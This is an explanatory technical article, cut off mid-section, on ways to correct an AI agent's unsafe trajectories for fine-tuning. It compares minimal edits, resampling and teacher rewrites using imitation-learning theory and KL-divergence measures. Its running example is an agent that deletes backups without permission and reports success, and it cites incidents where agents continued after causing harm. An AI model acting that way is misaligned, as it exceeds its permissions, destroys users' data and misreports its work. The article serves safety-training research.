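# Minimal edits versus full rewrites when correcting an AI agent's unsafe trajectories for training

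## Four ways to correct an unsafe trajectory, and why closeness to the agent matters

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a terminal, a browser or a mailbox. It works in a loop. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then writes some reasoning and an action. The environment returns an observation, such as a file listing or an error message, which the model reads before acting again. The full record of a run is called a trajectory. The part before a given action is called the prefix, and the agent chooses that action based only on the prefix. Much of the theory comes from imitation learning, the study of how machines learn from demonstrations. In that field, the agent is called a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action.

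When an agent acts unsafely, its developers can correct the fault in the trajectory and train the agent on the result, in the hope that it won't do the same thing again. Corrections range from replacing one action to having a stronger model write a whole new run. The value of the corrected data depends on how close it is to what the agent would produce itself and on how good the correction is. Closeness alone is not enough, because the failed run is the agent's own output and training on it would reinforce the unsafe behavior.

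### One failed run, corrected four ways

Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space on a server. The agent lists the files, checks their sizes, and finds 180 GB of database backups and 30 GB of cached downloads. It deletes the backups without permission, checks the disk again and reports success.

Runs like this happen in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Of the cases with known recoverability, 40% were unrecoverable. People presumably report disasters more readily than near misses, so these percentages describe reported cases, not how often agents fail in general.

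A single-step correction keeps the agent's own file listing and size check, but replaces only the deletion, perhaps with a message asking whether the backups can be deleted.

In a self-rewrite, the developer shows the agent its failed run, points out that it had no permission to delete the backups, and has it rewrite the action or the whole run. The new version might clear the cache, leave the backups alone and report 30 GB freed, in the agent's usual wording.

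In filtered resampling, the developer reruns the agent without telling it anything about the failure. The developer might run it sixteen times, either from the start or from just before the deletion. A safety critic (a model or program that judges whether an action or trajectory is safe) then discards every attempt that touches the backups, and any remaining attempts become training data. If none remain, the method produces no training data for this failure.

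In a teacher rewrite, a stronger or safer model writes the whole run. It might look up the retention policy first, then find a runaway log file that the agent would never have thought to look for, and leave the backups alone.

Developers can use the corrected text in training in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the target text, token by token. A preference pair contains a better response to a prompt (here, asking about the backups) and a worse one (deleting them), and training moves the model towards the better one. Loss masking leaves chosen parts of a trajectory visible to the model without training on them, so the agent can read a file listing without learning to write file listings. A removed instruction is one that the developer adds to get a good response, such as "never delete anything without permission", and removes before training so that the agent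 learns to behave that way without the reminder.

### The observations after the edit are false

An editor can remove a dangerous paragraph from a chat answer, smooth the transition, and leave the rest unchanged. A trajectory is harder to edit because it also contains text that the agent didn't write but that depends on the agent's actions. If an editor replaces only the deletion with a question, the next line still confirms a deletion, the disk check still shows 180 GB free, and the agent still takes credit for the deletion in its closing message. Fine-tuning on that record would train the agent to report work that never happened.

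The easiest method is to end the run right after the corrected action. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents whose users spread a harmful goal over several innocent-looking requests. Each training example consists of the agent's own prefix up to the last request, followed by one safe action (a valid command to stop). The method leaves the model's own weights frozen and trains only a small set of added parameters, which let a second pass of the same model read the prefix and steer the next action. Ending the run there works well when the right action is to stop, but in the disk-space run it would leave the agent with no example of what to do after it asks about the backups and gets an answer.

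Another model can simulate the rest of the run by inventing the user's reply and the later tool outputs, but the invented details may contradict each other, as when disk sizes don't add up. Resuming the run in a restored environment gives real observations instead. *SafeBranch* (2026) rolls a simulator for embodied agents back to an earlier state and turns the safe and unsafe branches into a preference pair on their shared history. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, Yin, Li and Wang (2026) reset the environment to its initial state where the task is executable and run the agent's repaired trajectory from the beginning, so that the verifier scores the repair's effects rather than its wording. Both methods need an environment that can be restored, as a file system can be from snapshots, so they don't work for actions that can't be undone, such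 as sending an email.

Correcting a trajectory also requires choosing where to cut it. The delete command is the visible fault, but the agent may have written "these backups look old, safe to remove" two steps earlier. If the prefix keeps that sentence, the corrected action will contradict it. In *SafeBranch*, a critic reads the preceding trajectory before choosing where to cut. Even so, in the paper's analysis of hazards that build up over several steps, only 255 of 390 regenerated branches avoided the same hazard.

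A cut can also come too late. Dai and colleagues discard every prefix in which the harm has already happened, because no next action can prevent it. That is sensible for their purpose, but the remaining data contain no examples of what an agent should do once it has caused harm. An agent halfway through deleting the backups, for example, should stop and tell the user, and the 68% figure suggests that agents are bad at this.

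### Two mismatches under one word

Training data is on-policy when the agent being trained produced it and off-policy when another source did. These terms don't distinguish the situations in a trajectory (the prefixes) from the actions taught in them (the targets), which can come from different sources. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, describing each training method by one distribution for contexts and another for labels. Ordinary imitation takes both from the teacher, and reinforcement learning takes both from the agent. A method can also combine the agent's situations with the teacher's actions.

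Sorted this way, the four corrections look like this:

| Method | Prefixes | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step correction | The agent's own, up to the fault | One action, from whoever writes the correction |
| Self-rewrite | The agent's own if it rewrites one action; its rewritten steps if it redoes the run | The agent's wording, with the fault pointed out |
| Filtered resampling | The agent's own | The agent's own, minus what the critic rejects |
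| Teacher rewrite | The teacher's, after the initial task | The teacher's |

The categories overlap, since an agent can write its own single-step correction. The table also shows why a minimal edit isn't necessarily close to the agent. A single-step correction removes the prefix mismatch up to the fault, but the agent may almost never write the corrected action at that point. Even one short action can then be a large mismatch, measured by how little probability the agent assigns to it.

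Dai and colleagues try to reduce that second mismatch by taking the target from the same model. They show it a collapsed view of the task, with the harmful goal stated openly, sample several responses, audit them, and attach a good one to the original prefix, where the goal is still scattered. The target is in the model's own words, but the model often wouldn't have made the same decision from the original prefix. The loss therefore depends on what the model already does from that prefix. If it stops safely, the example adds no corrective loss. If it decides correctly but gets the stop command wrong, the loss covers only that command's tokens. Otherwise, the loss covers the whole target.

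Removing an instruction or a hint creates a similar risk. If the only reason not to delete the backups was in the removed text, the agent learns to act on information it won't have, and may end up refusing deletions more or less at random. *SafeBranch* drops its critic's feedback before training, and its reviewers count a pair as usable only if the history itself justifies the safe action. Yin and colleagues avoid the problem in their fine-tuning stage by keeping the failed run and the verifier's feedback in the prompt and masking the loss on both. The drawback is that the agent practises repairing a failure it can see, while on a fresh task it has no failed run to look at.

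### Covariate shift and the length of the run

Prefixes matter even when the actions in the data are right, because of covariate shift, the mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets when it acts. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the resulting errors can compound, with a bound that grows with the square of the run's length.

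The setting is a run of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ for the expert. Suppose a learner trained to copy the expert picks a different action with probability $\epsilon$, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon .$$

The learner has $T$ chances to make a mistake. After a mistake, it may be in a state that the demonstrations never covered, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, up to $T$ more, so the total error can grow quadratically in $T$. Some problems do reach this growth, so a tighter analysis can't remove the square in general.

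Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the companion result. If $\epsilon$ is instead the error rate on the states that the learner itself visits, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon ,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards. If $u$ stays constant as runs get longer, the extra cost grows only linearly.

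With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $u = 2$, the copying bound allows 16 extra units of cost for a 40-step run and 64 for an 80-step run. The other bound allows 0.8 and 1.6. These are worst cases. For a concrete example, suppose an agent slips with probability 1% at each step and never recovers, with a cost of 1 for the slip and for every step after it. Its expected cost is $\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-0.99^t)$, about 7.2 for 40 steps and 25.3 for 80, so doubling the length multiplies the cost by about 3.5. If the agent instead recovered after two bad steps per slip, its expected cost would be roughly 0.8 for 40 steps and 1.6 for 80.

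However, an agent with a 1% error rate on the expert's states could easily have a 10% error rate on the states it reaches itself. DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues propose, is designed to lower that second rate. It first trains a policy on the expert's runs. The policy then acts, and the expert labels the states it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The algorithm adds those labels to all the earlier data, retrains the policy, and repeats the process.

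In the DAgger experiments with a kart-racing game, the learner that only copied the expert's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. The DAgger policy stopped falling off the track altogether after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the copying learner kept getting stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data had no examples of what to do when standing right next to one. Similarly, demonstrations from a teacher that never starts deleting backups don't show what to do once a deletion is under way.

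A single-step correction applies the idea behind DAgger to one state, pairing a situation the agent reached with a better action. But DAgger labels every state the learner visits and repeats this after each retraining, whereas a single batch of corrected faults covers one moment per run. Once the agent has learned to ask about the backups, it will reach states that follow the question, and the batch has no labels for those states unless someone collects new runs.

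### How far the theory carries over

The linear result depends on $u$, which is small if an expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps. But if the agent deletes the only backups, no expert can restore them. Counting that loss at every remaining step makes $u$ about as large as the number of steps left, so the growth is no longer linear. For irreversible actions, the theory therefore supports having correct labels in the situations just before the harm, but it doesn't guarantee that occasional mistakes will do little damage. The proof for DAgger also assumes a strongly convex loss, a condition that fine-tuning a large neural network does not meet.

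The case for quadratic error growth under copying has weakened too. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) re-analyses copying with the logarithmic loss, which supervised fine-tuning uses. If the expert is deterministic, parameters are shared across time steps, and the learner can represent the expert exactly, the error from plain copying also grows linearly, and labels on the learner's own states cannot improve on this without further assumptions. Language models share parameters across steps, but they may not meet the other conditions, because teachers usually sample their actions at random and a small student may be unable to represent a large teacher. For random experts, the paper finds that quadratic growth is in general unavoidable. It also allows that copying may be unstable in practice for reasons that existing theory is too coarse to capture. The possibility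 of quadratic growth is therefore a reason to worry about teacher-written prefixes, though it may not occur in a given agent.

There is some direct evidence of drift in language-model agents. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) notes that these agents drift through their own text as well as through the environment, because every earlier thought and tool call is part of the next prefix. Two runs can leave the disk in the same state and still give the model quite different prefixes. *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer) describes how the team turned partial coding runs into numerical vectors and compared student with expert at each turn. The gap widened steadily, even for students trained to imitate the expert, while runs by the expert alone stayed close to one another.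 This shows that students drift, but not how much of their failure rate is due to drift.

Li and colleagues come closer to answering the second question. They trained small models to fix software bugs, using either a teacher's complete runs or DAgger-style mixed runs, in which student and teacher took turns acting and the teacher labelled every step. On 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, the 4-billion-parameter student solved 22.9% after training on the teacher's runs and 27.3% after training on mixed runs. The 8-billion-parameter student solved 23.4% and 29.8%, respectively. The smaller gain is only about twenty tasks, but both students did better with mixed runs. Because the teacher wrote the targets in both conditions, the comparison mainly tests the effect of prefixes and can't show how much harm an unfamiliar target does. The tasks were also all bug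 fixes, and the study didn't measure whether the agent did anything unsafe while working on them.

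## Measuring how far a corrected trajectory lies from the agent

Developers can use several distance metrics to measure how unfamiliar a correction is to the agent, but two reasonable metrics can rank the same pair of corrections in opposite orders.

### Surprise per token

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. The surprise of a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, in units called nats. For a corrected text $y$ of $n$ tokens that follows a prefix $x$, the average surprise under the agent $p$ is

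$$\ell(y\mid x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A token with a probability of 61% has a surprise of 0.5 nats, and a token with a probability just under 2% has a surprise of 4 nats. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is $e^{\ell}$. The calculation takes one pass of the agent over the text, which can come from any writer, including a human.

Surprise depends on the wording as well as the decision. An agent might ask for permission in one run out of ten but have thousands of ways to phrase the question, so any one phrasing appears in far fewer than 10% of runs. Averaging over a long text also hides a short passage that matters. A low value doesn't prove that a text is close to what the agent would write. If the agent's ordinary output averages 0.5 nats per token, a text at 0.1 is unusual too, perhaps because it repeats itself.

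### KL divergence and its two directions

KL divergence compares distributions rather than single texts. Let $q$ be the distribution that produces the corrections and $p$ the agent's own, both for the same prefix. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right].$$

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, spell out how this relates to surprise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[-\log p(y)] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

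where $H(q)$, the entropy, is the writer's average surprise at its own text. Suppose the agent's own samples have a total surprise of 100 nats on average. All of that is entropy, and their KL divergence from the agent is zero. Now suppose an editor always inserts the same canned answer, which also has a surprise of 100 nats. The editor's entropy is zero, so the KL divergence is 100. Surprise can't tell the two sources apart. The drawback of KL is that estimating it requires the writer's probabilities or a great many samples, and a human editor or a closed model usually supplies neither.

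For a whole trajectory, KL divergence splits into steps. Writing $h_t$ for the prefix at step $t$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{h_t\sim q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big].$$

Observations cancel out of the sum because the real environment responds to a given action the same way whoever took it, though invented observations don't cancel. In a teacher rewrite, every step can add to the sum, and the expectation is over the teacher's prefixes. In a single-step correction, only the replaced action adds to the sum, apart from the effect of the developer picking prefixes from failed runs, which are more common in the data than in the agent's normal work.

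Swapping the arguments changes what the divergence measures: $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is large when the corrections contain things the agent would rarely write, whereas $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is large when the agent writes things that the corrections rarely contain. If the corrected data contain only safe outputs and the agent is sometimes unsafe, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is infinite, so it can't rank sets of safe corrections. It can still compare the agent before and after training, since both versions give every text a nonzero probability.

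Most of the evidence for caring about KL comes from that second use. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned models on a new task and measured how much performance the models lost on unrelated ones. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{tuned})$, measured on the new task alone, predicted this forgetting. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variance in a toy image task and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, and some cases where a larger divergence did not bring more forgetting. That correlation corresponds to about 27% of the variance for a straight-line fit, but the two results are hard to compare directly because the curves and tasks differ. Both studies measured lost abilities, and neither tested whether a low divergence makes a safety correction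 last.

### Edit distance, embeddings and classifiers

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. It takes little compute, and it is what people usually mean when they call a correction minimal. But it doesn't account for how likely the agent is to produce each text. Changing one word in a delete command, from the cache folder to the backup folder, has an edit distance of one but turns a safe action into a destructive one. Conversely, two runs sampled independently from the agent may share hardly any sentences, even though they come from the same distribution.

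Fréchet distance compares two collections of runs by meaning rather than by wording. An embedding model turns each run, or each partial run, into a vector. The developer then fits a Gaussian to the agent's vectors, with mean $\mu_a$ and covariance $\Sigma_a$, and another to the corrected ones, with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$. The squared distance is

$$d^2=\lVert\mu_a-\mu_c\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_a+\Sigma_c-2(\Sigma_a\Sigma_c)^{1/2}\right).$$

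The first term measures how far apart the centres are. The second compares the spread of the two collections, and in one dimension it reduces to $(\sigma_a-\sigma_c)^2$. The distance depends only on the means and covariances. For example, a fair coin that lands on $+1$ or $-1$ has the same mean and variance as a standard normal distribution, so the distance between the two is zero.

The result also depends on which differences the embedding model captures. Two runs that differ only in which folder the agent deleted may get nearly identical vectors. Small samples also limit the measurement. When Lauffer and colleagues measured drift in coding agents, they used vectors of 4,096 numbers and fitted each Gaussian to ten runs, but ten points can show variation in at most nine directions. The absolute distances therefore mean little by themselves. The measured gap is informative because the baseline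 distance between subsets of the expert's own runs is much lower.

A developer can also train a classifier to tell corrected runs from real ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The developer labels the two collections 0 and 1, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If both collections come from the same distribution, accuracy should stay near 50%, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{m})$ for $m$ held-out runs. With 400 held-out runs, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 55% is fair evidence of a difference. With 100 runs, it is 5 points, and an accuracy of 55% could easily be due to chance.

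The classifier's most confident guesses also show where the collections differ, which none of the other collection-level measures do. A developer might find that every corrected run contains the phrase "before I proceed", or a disk reading that contradicts the preceding command. However, accuracy near 50% may only mean that the classifier was too simple or had too little data.

Near-perfect accuracy is also hard to interpret. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024) connects the classifier's loss to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that never exceeds $\log 2$. For the best possible classifier, the cross-entropy loss, summed over the two collections, equals $\log 4$ minus twice that divergence. (The paper reverses the signs, which would give identical collections a negative loss.) Because of the ceiling, one telltale phrase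 in every corrected run can push the divergence to its maximum, and a complete rewrite can't score any higher. The agent's own safe runs, if there are any, make a better comparison than its failed runs, because a classifier that compares corrected runs with failed ones will learn that one group deletes backups, which is the difference the developer wanted.

### A worked example

In an illustrative example, an agent's run has 200 tokens with a surprise of 0.5 nats each. A single-step correction replaces the last 10 with tokens at 4 nats each. A teacher rewrite has 200 tokens at 1.2 nats each.

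| | Agent's run | Single-step correction | Teacher rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average surprise, all tokens | 0.5 | 0.675 | 1.2 |
| Total surprise | 100 | 135 | 240 |
| Average surprise, new tokens only | none | 4 | 1.2 |
| Probability of each new token | none | 1.8% | 30% |

The edit is closer on average, at $(190\times0.5+10\times4)/200=0.675$ nats. Yet its new tokens are more than three times as surprising as the rewrite's average.

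Fine-tuning responds to individual tokens. For a target token with probability $p$, the loss pushes up the model's raw score for that token with a strength proportional to $1-p$. The strength is 0.98 for an edited token, 0.70 for a token in the rewrite and 0.39 for a kept token. The kept tokens look as if they should dominate, because there are 190 of them. But when the agent samples from its own distribution, these pushes cancel on average at the start of training:

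$$\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla\log p(y)=\nabla\sum_y p(y)=0.$$

Full rewrites vary in phrasing from run to run, so their effects on the agent's phrasing partly cancel out in training. When a minimal edit changes ten tokens to make the agent ask for permission, the effects add up because the editor makes the same kind of change in every run. The edit therefore has a strong effect on one decision, whereas the rewrite has a milder effect on the whole run, including tone, formatting and the order of the steps.

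The cancellation isn't exact for corrected failures. The developer selected these runs because they went wrong, so the kept tokens over-represent whatever led to the fault, such as the remark that the backups look old. Masking the loss on the prefix removes that effect and also reverses the comparison, because the tokens in the loss now average 4 nats of surprise for the edit and 1.2 for the rewrite. A paper that reports average surprise without saying which tokens it averaged over could support either conclusion.

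Masking may also help by giving the edited tokens more weight in training. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that frequent, easy tokens can use up most of the training effort before the model learns the rare tokens that matter. In the example, only 10 of the 200 tokens are edited. If the loss is averaged over unmasked tokens, masking the other 190 multiplies the weight of each edited token by twenty.

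It isn't clear whether large updates on a few tokens do more good or harm. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) dropped the most surprising tokens from ordinary training data and matched the gains from training on text the model had written itself. That suggests self-written text helps largely because it has few surprising tokens. But a safety correction consists largely of surprising tokens, so dropping them would remove most of it. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) reports a similar problem. When it gave less weight to individual surprising tokens, a small model had difficulty learning the target mathematics, and the paper speculates that those tokens were essential. *InfoSFT* (2026) gives most weight to tokens in which the model has middling confidence, and reports a better balance between learning and forgetting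 in mathematics, code and reasoning. An edited token at 4 nats would fall well below that middle range. None of these papers used corrected agent runs.

### The closest safe distribution

Suppose a developer wants only safe outputs and otherwise wants to stay as close to the agent as possible. There is an exact answer. Fix a prefix, let $S$ be the set of safe outputs, and let $\alpha=\sum_{y\in S}p(y)$ be the probability that the agent is safe. The agent's distribution conditioned on safety is

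$$p_S(y)=\frac{p(y)}{\alpha}\ \text{ for } y\in S,\qquad p_S(y)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Take any distribution $q$ that produces only safe outputs. On those outputs $p(y)=\alpha\,p_S(y)$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{y\in S}q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\alpha\,p_S(y)}=-\log\alpha+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_S).$$

The first term is the same for every $q$. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when $q=p_S$. The minimum divergence is therefore $-\log\alpha$, and only $p_S$ achieves it. Lee and colleagues prove this result and use it to argue for safety data that the model writes itself.

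An example shows how much distance the second term can add. Suppose that, just before the deletion, the agent would delete the backups with probability 0.80, ask for permission with 0.12, clear the cache with 0.06 and refuse the task with 0.02. It is safe 20% of the time, so the minimum distance is $-\log 0.2=1.61$ nats. The closest safe distribution keeps the agent's own proportions among the safe actions, with 60% for asking, 30% for clearing the cache and 10% for refusing. An editor who always has the agent ask is 2.12 nats away, and one who always has it refuse is 3.91 nats away, although both edits are safe and replace a single action.

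In a toy image task in *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model directly on the correct labelling that diverged least from the original model. The model had to label digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. By the argument above, the least divergent labelling is the original model's own distribution over correct digits. Supervised training on it preserved more of the old skill than reinforcement learning did, and gave the best trade-off in the experiment. This is a clean test of the idea, but it used a small network with ten possible outputs.

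The result has a counterpart for comparing the agent before and after training. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) considers a new policy that succeeds with a chosen probability $\beta<1$. The least value of $\mathrm{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{new})$ again comes from keeping the original proportions within the successes and within the failures and changing only their totals. It equals

$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{\beta}+(1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}.$$

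For an agent that goes from 20% safe to 95% safe, this is 1.91 nats. For one that goes from 20% to 99%, it is 3.19 nats, and it grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches 1. Any further change in the proportions adds to the divergence.

### What it costs to sample from it

Filtered resampling draws from $p_S$ directly. Since each draw is safe with probability $\alpha$, the expected number of draws per safe output is $1/\alpha$.

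| Probability that the agent is safe | Least KL divergence (nats) | Expected draws per safe output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.61 | 5 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 9.21 | 10,000 |

The expected number of draws needed to get a safe output is $e$ raised to the least divergence, so each extra nat multiplies the expected number by about 2.7. In sixteen draws, the developer gets at least one safe output 97% of the time if 20% of the agent's outputs are safe, but only 15% of the time if 1% are.

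The probability $\alpha$ depends on the prefix and can fall sharply during a run. An agent might be safe in 90% of runs from the start of the task, but in only 2% of continuations once it has written that the backups look safe to remove. Restarting from the beginning then takes about 45 times fewer attempts per safe output. But most of the resulting runs never reach the dangerous moment, so they don't show the agent how to behave there.

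Some developers use a critic that gives a graded score, and keep the best of $n$ attempts. For a long time, papers gave the resulting divergence as exactly $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{best of } n\,\|\,p)\le\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n=8$ the bound is $2.08-0.875=1.20$ nats. It is nearly exact when each possible output is very unlikely and $n$ is modest, as with long texts and a finely graded score. It can be far above the true divergence when there are only a few outcomes. In the paper's example, with two equally likely outcomes, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with $n$.

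A pass/fail safety check behaves like the two-outcome case. If the agent is safe 20% of the time and the procedure breaks ties at random, best-of-8 has a divergence of about 0.92 nats. This is below the 1.61-nat minimum for outputs that are always safe, because all eight attempts are unsafe 17% of the time ($0.8^8$) and best-of-8 then returns an unsafe one. For training data, the developer has to discard those cases, and the remaining outputs have a divergence of 1.61 nats.

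### Where the least-KL result stops helping

The result doesn't show which safe output teaches best, and Lee and colleagues note that the target's divergence alone doesn't determine how well the trained model performs. The agent's safe runs may be safe for poor reasons. For example, it may have spared the backups because it never listed their folder. Conditioning on safety doesn't change the ratio of such runs to careful ones. A correction that checks the retention policy and explains the choice is more surprising, but it could train a better model despite the extra nats of divergence.

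The proof also assumes that the safety check is correct. Suppose the critic passes every safe output and wrongly passes 2% of the unsafe ones. If the agent is safe 20% of the time, about 7% of the accepted data are unsafe. If it is safe only 1% of the time, 66% are unsafe, because the agent produces far more unsafe outputs. In that second case, the critic's errors also make the divergence look better, lowering it from 4.61 nats to 3.51, because the accepted data now include some of the agent's usual unsafe behavior.

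In practice, the method fails in situations where the agent is almost never safe, which are the ones that most need correcting. With a fixed number of attempts per task, a task where the agent is safe in 20% of attempts contributes twenty times as many examples as one where it is safe in 1%, so the data come mostly from situations the agent already handles tolerably. Stricter filtering makes the imbalance worse. One baseline that Lee and colleagues tested keeps a task only when five attempts out of five are safe. Under that rule, a task at 90% safety has a 59% chance of being kept, and a task at 20% has a 0.03% chance.

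### Which prompt to score under

A common way to make safe outputs frequent is to add an instruction when sampling and remove it before training. The resulting text has one surprisal with the instruction and another without it. Suppose the agent asks before deleting 95% of the time when told "never delete anything without permission", and 1% of the time otherwise. The decision to ask then has a surprisal of 0.05 nats with the instruction and 4.6 without it. Fine-tuning uses the deployment prompt, which lacks the instruction, so 4.6 is the relevant figure. The wording can also sound strange once the instruction is gone, as in "As you instructed, I won't delete anything".

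Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied rewritten training answers in mathematics in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*. Usually, a model writes these answers after seeing the question, a reference solution and a request to rewrite it. The result is likely given all three, but may be unlikely given the question alone, which is all the model sees during fine-tuning. They therefore trained a rewriting model with a reward for low average surprise given only the question, alongside rewards for correctness and variety. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 45.21 on general benchmarks before fine-tuning, 43.17 after fine-tuning on the resulting rewrites, and 39.37 when the surprise reward was left out. This is good evidence that the choice of scoring prompt affects forgetting, although the study used single-turn mathematics answers and did not involve safety.

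The same gap in surprise can open between the repair prompt that Yin and colleagues use and a fresh task.

Adding an instruction can change the mix of safe outputs as well as how often the agent is safe. In the earlier illustration, suppose the instruction leaves the agent deleting 5% of the time, asking 30%, clearing the cache 15% and refusing 50%. Each safe output now takes only about 1.05 draws, but more than half of the safe outputs are refusals, compared with a tenth in the closest safe distribution. Their divergence from the agent under the plain prompt rises from 1.61 to 2.18 nats.

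Lee and colleagues bound that increase. For each safe output $y$, let $w(y)$ be its probability under the instruction divided by its probability without it. Let $V$ be the variance of $w$ under $p_S$, divided by the square of the mean of $w$. The extra divergence is at most $\log(1+V)$. If the instruction multiplies the probability of every safe output by the same factor, $V$ is zero and there is no extra divergence. In the illustration, the instruction makes refusals 25 times as likely and the other two safe actions only 2.5 times as likely. The bound is then 1.11 nats, while the actual increase is 0.57 nats.

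Worked examples in the prompt can similarly distort the mix of answers a model gives. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) analyses training a model to match the output distribution it has when shown a correct solution. The ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers stays the same only if the solutions shown raise both probabilities by the same factor, on a suitable average.

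In practice, the size of the shift depends on the prompt. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model tool-use problems with a demonstration for each. Its success rate rose from 42% to 100%, and its measured divergence from the unprompted model was 0.68 nats. A model fine-tuned on the demonstrations was 1.26 nats away. By the least-KL result, going from 42% to 100% should require at least 0.87 nats per response, which is more than the 0.68 measured, so the success rates and the divergence were probably sampled or averaged differently. The comparison between 0.68 and 1.26 is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

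Scoring each token under both prompts and subtracting the scores shows which parts of the text depend on the removed text. Shenfeld and colleagues use this difference as a reward, which is higher for tokens that the demonstration made more likely. The tokens that teach the agent something new are therefore those that are far from it under the deployment prompt and close to it under the helpful one. A correction with no such tokens would be very close to the agent and would teach it almost nothing new. But if a token is likely only because of a fact in the removed text, such as which folder holds the only copy of the data, the agent can't learn when to produce it.

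## Small revisions, own samples and stronger-model answers compared in chat training

Two 2024 studies directly compared small corrections with full rewrites. Both used chat models without tools, and neither was about safety. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two as preference pairs, and small corrections worked better, but only with one type of training. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) compared them as targets for supervised fine-tuning and found them about equally effective.

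### Four kinds of preference pair

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues wanted to improve Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, with help from the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. They built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts:

- Contrastive revisions: Llama answers, and GPT-4 Turbo revises the answer. The revision is the preferred answer. The prompt asks for something clearer, more correct and more engaging, and tells GPT-4 Turbo to copy whatever it doesn't correct.
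- Judged own samples: Llama answers twice, and GPT-4 Turbo picks the better answer.
- Judged answers from other models: these came with the public dataset that supplied the prompts. About 80% of the preferred answers came from models weaker than Llama.
- Stronger model preferred: GPT-4 Turbo writes its own answer from scratch, which always counts as better than Llama's.

The paper measures how similar the two answers in each pair are by Jaccard similarity (the number of tokens that occur in both answers divided by the number that occur in either) and by edit distance in characters. The last three columns below give Llama's gain in percentage points on the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, a set of 988 hard questions with known answers. Llama scored 41.45% before this training. Each figure is the best of 18 checkpoints. DPO and APO-zero, explained below, are two ways of training on pairs.

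| Preferred answer | Jaccard similarity | Edit distance | APO-zero | DPO | Fine-tuning on the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive revision | 43.1% | 1,108 | +7.65 | +0.55 | +0.65 |
| Judged own sample | 39.1% | 1,258 | +4.65 | +4.00 | +0.65 |
| Judged answer from another model | 18.1% | 1,203 | +0.80 | +1.10 | −1.95 |
| Stronger model's own answer | 24.4% | 1,607 | −1.70 | −5.00 | +2.45 |

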